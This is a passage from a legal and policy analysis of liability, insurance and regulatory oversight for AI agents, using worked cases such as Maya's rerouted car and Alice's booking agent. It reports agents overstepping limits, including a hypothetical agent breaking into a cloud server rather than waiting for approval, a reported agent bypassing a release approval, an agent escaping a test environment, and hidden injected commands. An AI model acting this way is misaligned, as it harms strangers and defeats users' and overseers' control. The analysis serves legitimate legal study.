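This objection is only partly convincing when applied to an agent provider. The directive refers to reasonably foreseeable use, which is wider than intended use. A provider that gives its agent a tool for sending destinations to cars can foresee that some of those cars will be moving. The rope comparison also fails because the agent itself chose the command to Maya's car, whereas it is the climber who chooses the rock.

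The objection is stronger for a model developer, which may supply thousands of companies and, as IMDA's working group recognised, has limited insight into how they will use the model. The developer cannot reasonably be expected to test for tyre shops, but it can test general properties, such as whether the model stays within a limit it has been given. The defence for component makers already protects the developer when the fault lies in how another company built the agent.

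The Singapore group noted that strict liability could spare users and third parties complicated disputes over blame, but might also create "unscoped liability and moral hazards". A provider that feared open-ended claims could block its agent from every machine except those of a few large partners. Users who knew that somebody else would always pay might give their agents careless instructions. The directive limits providers' exposure to open-ended claims by requiring a defect. It does less to discourage careless instructions when the victim is a stranger, because Maya's carelessness doesn't reduce what a maker owes the cyclist. National law may, however, let the maker recover some of that money from her afterwards.

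Makers also blame misuse by others, such as a user who gave a vague instruction or a company that connected the agent carelessly, and sometimes they are right. If Maya had disabled a safety check and told the agent to ignore the car's warnings, a court might well find that neither product was defective. But people normally say things like "get me to the tyre shop by 9:00" to an assistant, and the provider invited her to answer the agent's questions. Since the directive counts a user's lack of concentration as potentially foreseeable, the provider can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen its own prompts distracting her.

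The same reasoning applies to attackers. If a stranger hides a command in a calendar invitation and the agent opens somebody's windows in response, the provider can't reduce its liability by blaming the stranger, as long as the agent's vulnerability to hidden commands made it defective. The claimant must still have suffered a kind of damage that the directive covers, such as an injury or furniture ruined by rain.

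Finally, a provider may argue that nobody could have predicted what its agent did. The usual reply, as in negligence, is that the general type of failure was foreseeable, but Yao points out that this doesn't show how to divide fault between the user and the developer. Under the directive, the provider would have to prove that the most advanced knowledge available couldn't have revealed the defect. That will be difficult for risks researchers have already demonstrated publicly, such as hidden instructions that operate household devices. The defence might succeed for a new kind of interaction between two companies' agents that no laboratory had reproduced, at least in countries that keep it.

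## Negligence, strict liability and compensation when no defect is shown

If nobody can prove a defect in the agent, the model or the car, an injured person in Britain or Singapore usually has to show that somebody was careless. IMDA's working group tested how well this requirement works for agents with a hypothetical case in which everyone seems to have behaved sensibly.

### Alice's agent breaks into a server

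Company Y supplies a computer-use agent as a personal assistant. The company's terms allow everyday tasks, forbid illegal ones, and make users responsible for everything the agent does, including unexpected actions. Alice keeps her phone number and card details in a document hosted by cloud company Z, and gives the agent a secure link to it. Each time she gives the agent a new task, she tells it to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact.

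One day Alice asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class. Booking opens at midnight, when Alice is asleep and Z's service is down for maintenance. The agent can't open the document, so it breaks into Z's servers. The break-in prolongs the outage and costs Z money. The agent also accidentally makes other customers' documents public, and some of those customers lose money to identity theft.

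In its written reasoning, the agent rated the break-in as high-impact and noted that it would normally have consulted Alice. It went ahead because it couldn't reach her and the class might fill up.

### Whether anyone owed the strangers a duty

Z and its customers must first show that the defendant had a legal duty to take care not to harm them. The group agreed that Alice and each company could foresee that their carelessness might cause damage. But Singapore law also requires proximity, a close and direct enough relationship between the two sides. Y had no dealings with Z's customers, and a duty to them would be close to a duty to everyone. One reply was that companies release agents for use on a huge scale and already have to patch them, so they should have people like Z's customers in mind. Some members also thought that the more control a company has over an agent, the closer its relationship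 to the agent's potential victims.

Under English law, whether a developer owes a duty of care may depend on how general its product is. A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm's summary of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's July 2026 statement, explains that the developer of a narrow application may owe a duty if it should have known that errors were likely, hard to detect and harmful. The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe one for uses it couldn't foresee. Y falls between the two, because it built a finished product but sold it for almost any task.

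The success of a negligence claim also depends on the kind of loss. English courts rarely allow claims for purely financial loss unless the defendant took on responsibility for the claimant's interests, whereas Singapore's courts apply one test to every kind of loss. Z might therefore find it harder to recover its lost income in London than in Singapore. The cyclist in Maya's case can more easily establish a duty of care, because courts readily recognise a duty not to injure people physically.

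### What each party should have done

The next step is breach, which means falling below the standard of a reasonable person or company in the same position. IMDA's group started from what each party could control.

| Party | Precautions the group considered | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and disclose how often it fails to ask for confirmation | It can't anticipate every use. |
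| Tool provider | Block websites known to be harmful | The browser tool worked correctly, and the break-in may not have involved such a site. |
| Company Y | Test whether the agent breaks rules to finish a task, and give Alice ways to supervise it | Nobody has settled how much testing is enough. |
| Alice | Tell the agent when to ask, and watch what it does | An assistant that needs constant watching is little use. |
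| Z | Maintain standard security, and perhaps add tests that keep agents out | It may not have expected agents to use its service. |

Members disagreed about how much the model developer should have to do. Some would expect it to guard only against general risks, such as invented facts and leaked data. Others thought its control over the model obliged it to do more, and to tell other companies more about the remaining risks.

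The group suggested judging Alice as a "reasonable non-technical user", and by that standard she probably took enough care. Y faces a greater risk of liability. Its disclaimer may limit what it owes Alice, but Z and its customers never agreed to it. Y also seems to have relied on the agent itself to follow Alice's instruction to ask first. A check outside the model might have stopped the break-in, though it would have had to detect an attack among thousands of ordinary clicks.

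### Proving the cause

A claimant must normally show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. The agent's written reasoning may not be accurate, but if it is, better instructions from Alice would have made no difference, because the agent correctly interpreted the ones it had and acted against them. Blaming the harm on the model's training is even harder, because there is no agreed number of training examples that makes a model "properly trained".

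English courts can help a claimant who struggles to prove what caused the harm. They can draw conclusions against a company that failed to keep records, and experts can rerun the agent with different safeguards to see what changes. If several careless parties were involved in a single harm, it may be enough to show that one of them "materially contributed" to it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). In *Fairchild*, a 2002 case about workers who breathed asbestos dust under several employers, the House of Lords went further and held that it was enough that each careless employer had materially increased the risk.

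These two rules help only a claimant who has already proved carelessness. A court can sometimes infer carelessness too. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Anat Lior gives the example of an automated car that runs a red light, where a court may infer fault without examining the car's data. A court might do the same when an agent breaks into a server, unless Y could show how this can happen to a careful company.

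### The type of harm and the way it came about

Finally, the loss must not be too remote. Here too, the defendant generally only needs to have been able to foresee the type of harm, not exactly how it came about.

The leading case on foreseeable harm is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Workers left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it, and a boy knocked a lamp into the hole. The vapour exploded and burned him badly. He won because it was foreseeable that a child would burn himself on a lamp, even though the explosion was not. IMDA's group applied this reasoning to a trading agent that steals from other people's accounts. The company that deployed it should have foreseen that the agent could lose people money, though it may not have foreseen theft.

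The result depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. Financial loss is an obvious risk of giving an assistant someone's card details, but damage to a cloud company's servers is a much less obvious one. The group considered the argument that the break-in was an abnormal escalation from everyday errands.

Some members argued, much as the Law Commission did, that if agents are known to be unpredictable, any harm they cause may be foreseeable. They could add that somebody chose to give the agent so much freedom. Treating all such harm as foreseeable goes too far as a general rule, because it would give providers no guidance on what to test for.

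A narrower version of the argument is more convincing. Unpredictable systems often fail in similar ways, so once one kind of failure is public, a company can foresee more failures of that kind even if it can't predict when they will happen. The group had heard about a real agent that had fixed a bug and needed the head of engineering to approve the release. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a way around the approval. That case is close to what Alice's agent did, except that it didn't involve a break-in.

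In July 2026, two months after the paper came out, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world*. The Australian booking incident followed in August. A court would judge Y by what it should have known when it was allegedly careless, so a break-in that was arguably too remote in 2024 could easily be foreseeable in 2027.

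The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, unless "acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable" (quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*). That exception refers to the kind of *act*, whereas *Hughes* was about the type of *harm*. The difference could help Y, which might have foreseen financial loss without foreseeing a break-in. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce also accepts that courts may struggle to hold providers liable for highly autonomous systems unless the law develops.

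### When everyone was careful

Suppose Y's testing is as thorough as any court could ask and reduces the chance of a break-in to one in ten million tasks. If customers set 20 million tasks a day, Y's agents will still break into something about twice a day. If further testing would cost far more than the harm it prevented, Y is probably not negligent. The victims then get nothing from Y in negligence, even though Y could predict roughly how many there would be.

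IMDA's group did not decide who should bear such losses. It listed considerations such as how clearly companies had disclosed the risks, how reasonable it was to rely on the agent, and whether the parties who benefit also carry the risk. Z's customers have a good case on the last point, because Y earns money from the agent and Alice gets her class, while the customers whose documents leaked gain nothing.

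### Yao's three kinds of interaction

Yao, at Stanford University, proposes a different starting point, which is how the harmful step related to the user's plan. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who explains acting together as a matter of people's plans fitting into each other. Yao doesn't claim that software shares plans in this sense, only that users treat it as though it does. The framework sorts cases into three kinds:

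- In **pure tool use**, the person controls every step, as with a calculator. The ordinary rules on defects and warnings apply.
- In **joint planning**, the user may set a goal and leave the method to the agent. Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, since clients are generally not liable for a contractor's methods, and would hold the developer or deployer responsible for dangerous ones. If the agent gives advice and a person acts on it, the comparison is with a professional who must question a consultant's advice.
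- In **autonomous drift**, the agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it. Yao compares this to an employee on a "frolic", who has abandoned the job for some private purpose. The user is not liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a design that allowed the drift.

A court would sort a case by using the agent's log to answer four questions. Did the user set an overall goal? Does a chain of recorded subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step? Did the agent have permission for the step? Did the agent do something high-risk without asking, such as an irreversible act or one that affects strangers?

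One of Yao's cases is a dispute from February 2026. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain a free software project, reported that an AI agent had published a personal attack on him after the project rejected the agent's code. The agent's operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, submit fixes, respond to comments and blog about its work, and had not read the post before it was published.

Yao divides this case into stages. The original assignment was joint planning, because the operator set a lawful goal and left the details to the agent. The personal attack moved towards drift, since nothing in the instructions called for it. Publishing it was a high-risk step taken without confirmation. The operator's share of the blame depends on how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs. The developer or deployer may bear the main responsibility if the system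 had no review step before publication.

Alice's case counts as joint planning under the same questions. The agent broke in to get her the class she wanted, but she hadn't permitted that and it didn't ask. Y would therefore be the main defendant, and Alice probably wouldn't be liable.

Yao's framework compares software to contractors and employees, but the comparisons fail on the question of who should compensate the injured person. A contractor who injures someone can be sued, and so can an employee who was acting outside the job. Software can't pay, so Yao transfers the liability to the developer, which neither of these old rules would do. That may be good policy, but it needs a separate justification.

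Sorting cases this way also depends on what the agent recorded. If the agent that criticized Shambaugh had written that a public complaint might get its code accepted, the attack would look like a means to the operator's goal, and strict liability might no longer apply. Yao would count missing or self-serving logs against whoever controlled them. But a model can also give a plausible but inaccurate reason when nobody has tampered with the log.

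### The case for strict liability, and its limits

Under strict liability, Z's customers wouldn't have to prove which company had been careless. Y would pay for both of its daily break-ins, so it would have a reason to look for safeguards beyond those a court would demand, and to stop offering tasks that cause more harm than they are worth. Negligence gives a company less reason to drop such tasks, because a company that takes reasonable care on each task doesn't pay for the harm that remains, however many tasks it sells.

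Critics in IMDA's group worried about the scale of the liability. An agent can expose thousands of people's documents in a night, while a faulty kettle usually damages one kitchen. Members also disagreed about whether to treat agents like the hazardous activities already subject to strict liability. Some found the comparison with *Rylands v Fletcher*, a case about a burst reservoir, useful, while others hesitated to call agents dangerous things. In the United States, the law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they consider AI socially useful. California's AB 316 doesn't change this, because it removes a defence but leaves the need to prove fault.

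Members raised the risk of careless users and also objected that strict liability treats a company that invested in safety the same as one that didn't. This second objection is only partly true, because the safer company should have fewer accidents to pay for. Others replied that a company that knowingly releases an unpredictable product shouldn't escape liability just because it was careful.

The group discussed several compromises, which would have quite different effects in Alice's case.

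| Proposal | Effect in Alice's case |
|---|---|
| Strict liability for high-risk uses only | Probably none, because booking a class is an everyday task. |
| A cap on the amount | Y would know its maximum loss, but the victims of a large leak might receive only part of theirs. |
| Liability limited by distance, such as one or two "hops" from the agent | Z is one hop away, because the agent entered its servers. Its customers are arguably two. |
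| Strict liability in consumer cases only | It could apply, because Y supplied the agent to a consumer, but lawmakers would have to decide whether a business such as Z could claim. |
| A shifted burden of proof | Y would have to prove that it took care. If it could, the victims would still lose. |

The high-risk category is a poor fit for agents because a general-purpose agent can turn a harmless task into a dangerous one. Shifting the burden of proof would help people who can't access a company's records, but it would not compensate anyone when every company had actually been careful.

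### Paying the cyclist first and recovering later

The group also considered making one party compensate the victim at once and then claim from the others. Britain has already given insurers this role for self-driving cars. Under section 2 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer is liable for the damage. The victim doesn't have to prove a defect or carelessness. The insurer can then claim from anyone else liable to the victim, such as the carmaker.

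The scheme covers death, injury and most property damage, but not damage to the car itself. It applies only to vehicles that ministers have listed as able to drive themselves safely. *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, an April 2025 policy brief from Interface that proposes similar ideas for AI agents, noted that such vehicles were not yet in use on British roads, so there was little evidence of how well the scheme works.

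Suppose Maya's car qualifies, and the cyclist's injuries are worth £200,000. The result depends on how the accident happened:

- **The car brakes hard and blocks the cycle lane.** The insurer should pay the full £200,000. It might argue that the car was no longer "driving itself", which the Act defines as a mode that nobody needs to control or monitor. That argument looks weak, because the car is supposed to stop safely even if Maya never responds.
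- **The car slows gently and the cyclist, following too closely, hits it.** The cyclist must show that the car at least partly caused the accident. If a court agreed but put 75% of the blame on the cyclist, the insurer would pay £50,000.
- **Maya takes the wheel after eight seconds and swerves.** Section 2 probably doesn't apply, because she was controlling the car. The cyclist would have to prove that she drove carelessly, and her ordinary motor insurance would pay.

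In the first two versions, the cyclist doesn't have to wait while the companies argue about the agent. The insurer takes on that argument and faces the same legal obstacles, because it can recover only from someone the cyclist could have sued. It could claim against the carmaker that the car was defective, but it would probably have to prove negligence by the agent provider, since British product liability law may not cover software alone. Still, an insurer can afford experts and may have seen similar accidents before.

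People injured on the road are compensated even if nobody was careless and nothing was defective, because the insurer bears the loss and spreads it across its customers' premiums. However, car owners may then pay for accidents that agents helped to cause, which leaves agent providers with less reason to prevent them.

### What a similar scheme for agents would need

Interface suggests insurance that pays an agent's victims promptly and then recovers the money from whoever was responsible. British drivers must insure the cars they use, but for agents the provider seems a better choice than the user to buy the insurance, because it sees problems across all its customers and can fix them. Providers that give their software away may have no money for premiums. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau, which motor insurers fund, compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers, and agents would need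 something similar.

The scheme would also need an equivalent of "driving itself" for agents. Interface proposes five levels of autonomy, with liability moving from the user to the developer as the user loses control. It acknowledges that researchers don't yet have a good way to measure these levels. An agent can also change level during a task, for example if Alice approves one step and sleeps through the next.

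Most importantly, lawmakers would have to decide which losses to cover. An exact copy of section 2 would cover injuries and property damage, but not Z's lost income or the money its customers lost to identity theft. Covering financial losses would make the scheme far more useful for agents but also far harder to price, so it would probably need a cap.

Unlike agents, cars also need official authorisation. Interface concludes that users should therefore take more care in choosing an agent, and warns against a rule that lets them off entirely. The 2018 Act partly addresses this problem. The insurer still pays an injured stranger, but can recover money from the car's owner, if the policy allows it, when the accident results directly from the owner's forbidden changes to the car's software or failure to install an update the owner should have known was critical for safety. An agent's insurer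 could likewise pay the injured person and recover money from a user who had switched off a safeguard.

### What insurers cover and exclude

Many older business policies don't mention AI, so they may cover an agent's accident simply because nothing excludes it. Insurers call this "silent AI" and are starting to end it. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard policy wording many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation if they arise out of generative AI. The US insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" exclusion for some directors' and professional liability policies that extends to almost any use or development of AI.

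In November 2026, Lucas reported in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that AI exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most businesses hadn't checked theirs. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to help insurers price AI risks, says in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. She has a commercial interest in the problem, but the new exclusions support her general point.

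The words "arising out of" will probably cause disputes, as the title *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) suggests. American courts often read them as requiring only some causal connection. If an agent schedules a shop's cleaning for midday and a customer slips on the wet floor, the shop would call this an ordinary accident, but its insurer could argue that it arose out of AI.

Cyber insurance raises a different problem, which is whether an agent's actions count as a hack. Insurers have spent years defining the term, and agents are now testing those definitions, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Alice's agent clearly broke into Z's servers, but the agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a valid token, so an insurer could argue that no hack occurred.

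Some insurers sell cover for AI. Since 2025, the Canadian company Armilla has offered policies through the Lloyd's of London market that can pay when an AI system performs worse than expected. Yao notes that HSB, part of the German reinsurer Munich Re, introduced AI liability insurance for small businesses in March 2026. Yao also suggests lower premiums for agents that ask for confirmation and keep good logs, which would reward safer designs without a new law.

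An AI exclusion in Maya's motor policy couldn't defeat the cyclist's claim, because insurers can't contract out of their liability under section 2. But if the agent provider's policy excludes AI and the provider is a small company, Maya's insurer could win its case against the provider and still collect nothing.

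## Where oversight can stop or correct an agent

Insurers pay after an accident, so someone else has to stop a faulty agent or correct it before it repeats the mistake. The user often can't do this. Alice was asleep when her agent broke into a server, and Maya had 22 seconds to react. The table lists the other parties that could intervene.

| Who | What it can see | What it can stop | How fast | What it can't know |
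|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Prompts and commands that pass through its servers | One output, or a provider's access to the model | Seconds for an output, hours for a provider, weeks to retrain the model | What the agent's commands set in motion |
| Agent provider | The instruction, the agent's steps and the replies it receives | One action, one tool, or the agent for every user | Under a second for an automatic check, hours or days for an update | Facts that other systems don't report, such as a car's speed |
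| Credential issuer | Which agent asked for access, to what and when | New access, and sometimes existing access | Immediately for new tokens, minutes or hours for old ones | What the agent does with a valid token |
| Payment network | The amount, the payee and sometimes the agent's identity | A payment | About a second beforehand, weeks to reverse it | Whether the user wanted the purchase |
| Target operator | Every request to its own system | Any of those requests | Immediately | The user's instruction, and often whether an agent sent the request |
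| Device or vehicle maker | The machine's speed, position and condition | A command or a movement | A fraction of a second | Why the user wants it, and what other devices are doing |
| Regulator | Reports, complaints and documents it demands | A product or function across a whole market | Days to months | Individual actions as they happen |

The first row assumes that the developer runs the model itself. A developer that publishes the model for anyone to download can't see how people use it or cut off their access.

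### Fast acts and repeated ones

An act that is fast and irreversible needs an automatic check just before it takes effect, run by a party that has the relevant facts. That party is the carmaker for a moving car and the target operator for a database deletion, which is why a delay at Railway would have protected PocketOS even after every earlier safeguard had failed. The agent provider should run its own check, because only the provider can compare the action with the user's instruction. Payments are easier to reverse, since a customer can often dispute a card payment for months, but an instant bank transfer is usually final within seconds.

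Detecting repeated faults requires someone who sees many cases. Suppose a provider's customers make 100,000 bookings a day across 300 websites, and in one booking out of 10,000 the agent removes a stranger, as in the Australian fitness class. Each website gets about one such removal a month and may treat it as an ordinary complaint. The provider could find ten on the first day if it looked for them. A model developer can compare agents from different providers that share its model. A regulator can compare different models, but by then the fault may be months old.

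Public authorities can act quickly if companies prepare for it. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules that let local emergency officials send driverless-car companies an electronic boundary around an emergency. The companies must direct their cars to leave the area within two minutes. No similar channel exists for AI agents. If one did, a hospital under cyber-attack could use it to make agent providers keep their agents out.

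### What happens when Maya withdraws a credential

In the earlier example of three linked tokens, Maya's approval ran until 8:45. Her agent's token for the shop's agent ran until 8:20, and the shop's agent had a token for the booking service until 8:11. Suppose Maya disconnects her agent at 8:08.

1. **The login service cancels her approval.** It refuses to issue or renew tokens under it. OAuth's revocation standard recommends that cancelling a refresh token should also cancel the access tokens that came from the same approval, but doesn't require it.
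2. **Other services find out, or don't.** A service that asks the login service about every token refuses the agent immediately. Many services check only the signature and expiry time, which is quicker, so the shop's agent might accept the old token until 8:20.
3. **Sub-agents may carry on.** The login service can cancel the shop's agent's token if it recorded that the token came from Maya's approval. If another company issued the token, that company needs a message. The OpenID Foundation has standards for such messages, but both companies must support them. Otherwise the token works until 8:11.
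4. **Completed actions stand.** A booking made at 8:07 remains a booking, and a car that has accepted a destination keeps driving towards it.

Short-lived tokens limit the damage, but an agent that sends two requests a second can still send 600 in the last five minutes of a token's life. If the agent uses Maya's logged-in browser, it has no credential of its own to revoke, so she has to end the whole session to stop it.

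Revocation can also prevent repairs. Once Maya has disconnected her agent, it no longer has permission to cancel the slot it booked. Someone has to decide, perhaps within minutes, whether an agent has made a mistake or an attacker controls it. If it has made a mistake, its provider should stop new work, cancel open tasks, leave unfinished ones in a safe state, and only then withdraw the credentials. If an attacker controls it, the provider should withdraw the credentials first and have a person or a separate program clean up.

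### The AI Act's providers and deployers

When an agent is a high-risk system, the EU's AI Act gives most duties to the agent provider. The provider must manage the system's risks, register it, monitor it after sale, report serious incidents and correct faults. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and suspend its use if it appears to present a risk. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) also describe the role of the model developer, which has separate duties if its model poses a systemic risk. They argue that agents widen the gaps between these companies, partly because an agent provider may not get enough information about the model to oversee it properly.

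This division works better for the tyre shop than for Maya. The Act doesn't treat private use as deployment, so Maya has no duty to monitor or suspend her agent. That is reasonable, since few private users could do either well, but the Act doesn't assign a deployer's duties to anyone else.

The duties of Maya's provider depend on whether her agent is high-risk. Booking tyres is not a listed use, but the agent could still count as high-risk under draft guidelines from May 2026. They treat a general-purpose system as intended for high-risk uses unless its provider clearly excludes them in all its materials. DLA Piper (2026) warns that a clause in the terms of service may not be enough to exclude them. A provider that advertises one agent for everything, including recruitment, might therefore have high-risk duties for the same agent that books Maya's tyres. Enzai, a company that sells AI-governance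 software, reads the draft as treating an agent and its sub-agents as one system, so a provider couldn't avoid the rules by dividing the work among sub-agents.

Since August 2026, an agent that interacts with people has had to disclose that it is AI. Under the EU's final guidelines, it must also disclose whom it is acting for, according to Mishcon de Reya. That would help a receptionist who wants to know whom to contact about a strange call, but it would not help when the agent only clicks a button on a booking page.

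The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that the Act covers agents but calls the Commission's thinking about them "only preliminary". In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) advise providers to start by listing every action their agent can take in the outside world, every system it connects to and everyone it affects. They conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently comply if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

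### Recalling software

The EU's AI Office supervises an agent if one company built both the agent and its model. Otherwise, national market surveillance authorities supervise the agent and the AI Office supervises the model. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendments delaying the high-risk duties also expanded the AI Office's role.

These authorities can demand documents, examine source code under certain conditions, impose fines and have a system withdrawn or recalled. Gardhouse and colleagues also identify a power particularly useful for overseeing agents, that of asking other companies to restrict the APIs through which people reach a system. An authority could use it against a foreign provider that ignored its orders.

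Under the AI Act, recalling a system can mean disabling it as well as having it returned. A provider can disable an agent remotely if it runs the agent on its own servers. But the Act's definition of a recall refers to systems supplied to deployers, so it does not clearly cover an agent used privately. The EU's general product safety rules provide a fallback for consumer products outside the Act's high-risk category. A recall cannot reliably reach a copy that someone has downloaded and modified.

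Authorities must also learn about a fault before they can recall anything. The Act requires no official approval before sale, and providers classify their own systems. Experts in one study, cited by Gardhouse and colleagues, could not clearly classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. Providers must report a serious incident once they establish a causal link to their system, but the evidence of that link may be spread across several companies. An injured cyclist can complain to an authority but can't sue under the Act itself.

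### British powers over vehicles in use

Britain has designed much stronger powers for self-driving cars, although the scheme is not yet running. The UK's 2024 Act requires a public register that names the authorised self-driving entity for each authorisation. Ministers can change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation without the entity's consent if the car breaks a requirement, commits a traffic infraction or no longer drives safely and legally everywhere it is authorised to. They can also suspend an authorisation on suspicion alone while they investigate.

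A suspension takes effect when ministers issue the notice, unless they specify a later time. The person in the driving seat then no longer counts as a user-in-charge and loses the immunity that comes with it. Maya could become legally responsible for the driving while reading a newspaper, so ministers must also set requirements that make people less likely to use a suspended vehicle unknowingly. Suspending an agent would create the same problem, because a user who doesn't know the agent has stopped may assume it has paid her rent.

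The Department for Transport also lists milder sanctions, including fines and compliance notices, for authorised entities and the licensed operators that oversee journeys with no user-in-charge. Either can face prosecution for misleading regulators about safety. Separate inspectors will investigate incidents to find causes rather than assign blame, much as air accident investigators do.

### The US executive order and official guidance

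A US executive order of June 2026 is narrower. According to Baker McKenzie, it directs the Department of Justice to prioritize prosecuting people who hack with AI, and it specifically covers using agents to obtain data illegally. Prosecutors might use it against someone who hijacked Maya's agent, but it provides no way to suspend a badly designed agent with honest users.

Official guidance covers ordinary faults better, but it is mostly voluntary. In its January 2026 framework, Singapore asks organisations to limit an agent's tools and permissions in advance, make named people accountable, test and monitor the agent, and help users take responsibility for their part. Guidance on adopting agents from the US cyber-security agency CISA and its partners, including Australia's ASD, recommends giving agents as little access as possible, logging what they do and assigning clear responsibility for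 them.

Spain's data protection authority published guidance in February that adopts a "rule of 2", according to Smith's newsletter post *AI Agents Under EU Law*, which has the same title as the paper he co-wrote. As security engineers usually state the rule, an agent working unsupervised should have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted content, accessing sensitive data, and changing or sending things. Maya's agent had all three in the invoice attack described earlier.

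### California's freeway ban on Waymo

In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless taxis, which were already in service, from the state's freeways. The taxis had been entering closed freeway work zones for months. According to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the company paused freeway rides in May and filed a federal recall report in June describing more than a dozen of these incidents. It later resumed the rides.

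On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. On 11 November, the DMV changed Waymo's permit to bar driverless freeway driving. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes the DMV's finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety". In a statement to KQED, the DMV stressed that the new incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrective measures (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

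The order became public on 17 November. It applied only in California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists these cities among the five areas where Waymo had offered freeway rides. Waymo's taxis kept running on city streets. To return to California's freeways, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The DMV set no timetable.

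The DMV restricted only the setting where the failure recurred. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated" and pointed out that nobody was hurt on Route 101. It also reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but that figure is an average, which doesn't rule out a repeated failure in one setting.

Until April 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could formally sanction a self-driving car company only by suspending or revoking its permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). When cars from the company Cruise blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the DMV negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet instead of banning it completely. That October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet, and the DMV then withdrew the company's driverless permit over claims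 that Cruise had misrepresented the crash. The April 2026 rules let the DMV limit where, when and in what weather a fleet drives.

### What an authority would need to suspend an agent

If several people were injured after the same agent rerouted moving cars, an authority that wanted to act as the DMV did would first need a register of agents that can make payments or command machines. The EU's database covers only high-risk systems. A useful register would list each provider, the current versions of its agents and the kinds of system they can operate, but it wouldn't need to list every temporary copy.

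The authority would also need incident reports. The DMV used to learn about stranded driverless cars from social media and the news, but companies must now report them, including how long each car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. Police can also issue notices of traffic violations, and manufacturers have 72 hours to respond (Covington, 2026). For agents, reportable events could include irreversible actions without the required approval, attempts to get around a restriction, and commands sent after the user withdrew permission. Target operators should be able to report them too, because a provider may notice late, as Anthropic did with the false police tip, or not at all.

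Someone has to be responsible for correcting an agent's behavior. In *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman explains that a driverless car combines hardware and software, so "the manufacturer is the entity responsible for correcting the behavior". The agent provider is the closest equivalent to the manufacturer. Even if it did not cause the fault, it can disable a tool or change models while the companies involved dispute who did.

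Finally, the authority would need a way to suspend some of an agent's functions. It could order the provider to disable destination changes in moving cars, and ask carmakers to reject that command from the provider's agents. Maya could still use her agent to book tyres. For such a suspension to work, agents would have to identify their provider and version to the carmaker, and providers would have to build functions that they can switch off separately. Before lifting the suspension, the authority could ask for tests on the same kind of journey, as the DMV asked Waymo for evidence about construction zones.

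### Power, privacy and small developers

Suspending an agent can also cut off the people who rely on it. A blind user may rely on an agent to use her bank's website, and one change to a shared directory of approved agents could exclude hers from thousands of shops. A government could abuse the power to suspend agents against a provider it disliked, and a dominant platform could use it against a rival. The British vehicle scheme offers some safeguards. Companies can appeal, and a suspension based on suspicion must end soon after the investigation unless ministers find grounds for further action. An agent scheme could also require the authority to suspend no more of an agent's functions than is needed to contain the danger. But an appeal that takes months would be too slow for a user who needs the agent for something urgent, such as paying rent.

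Oversight also threatens privacy. Interface proposes mandatory logs and suggests agent IDs, which would help investigators. But if Maya's agent used the same ID everywhere, shops, banks and carmakers could combine their records about her. To suspend a faulty version, an authority usually needs only the provider's name and the version number, which thousands of users may share. The provider could separately store the record linking the agent to Maya and disclose it only under a court order. This would protect customers of a very small provider less, because the provider's name alone might narrow the search to a few people.

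The most practical objection is that small developers can't meet the same duties as large companies. Waymo can afford to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, as California requires, but a student who publishes a free agent can't. Compliance is already demanding for companies. Nannini and colleagues set out 12 steps for agent providers and map eight other EU laws alongside the AI Act. Duties could depend on how much harm an agent can do and how many people use it. California similarly requires 50,000 miles of testing at each stage for light driverless vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones.

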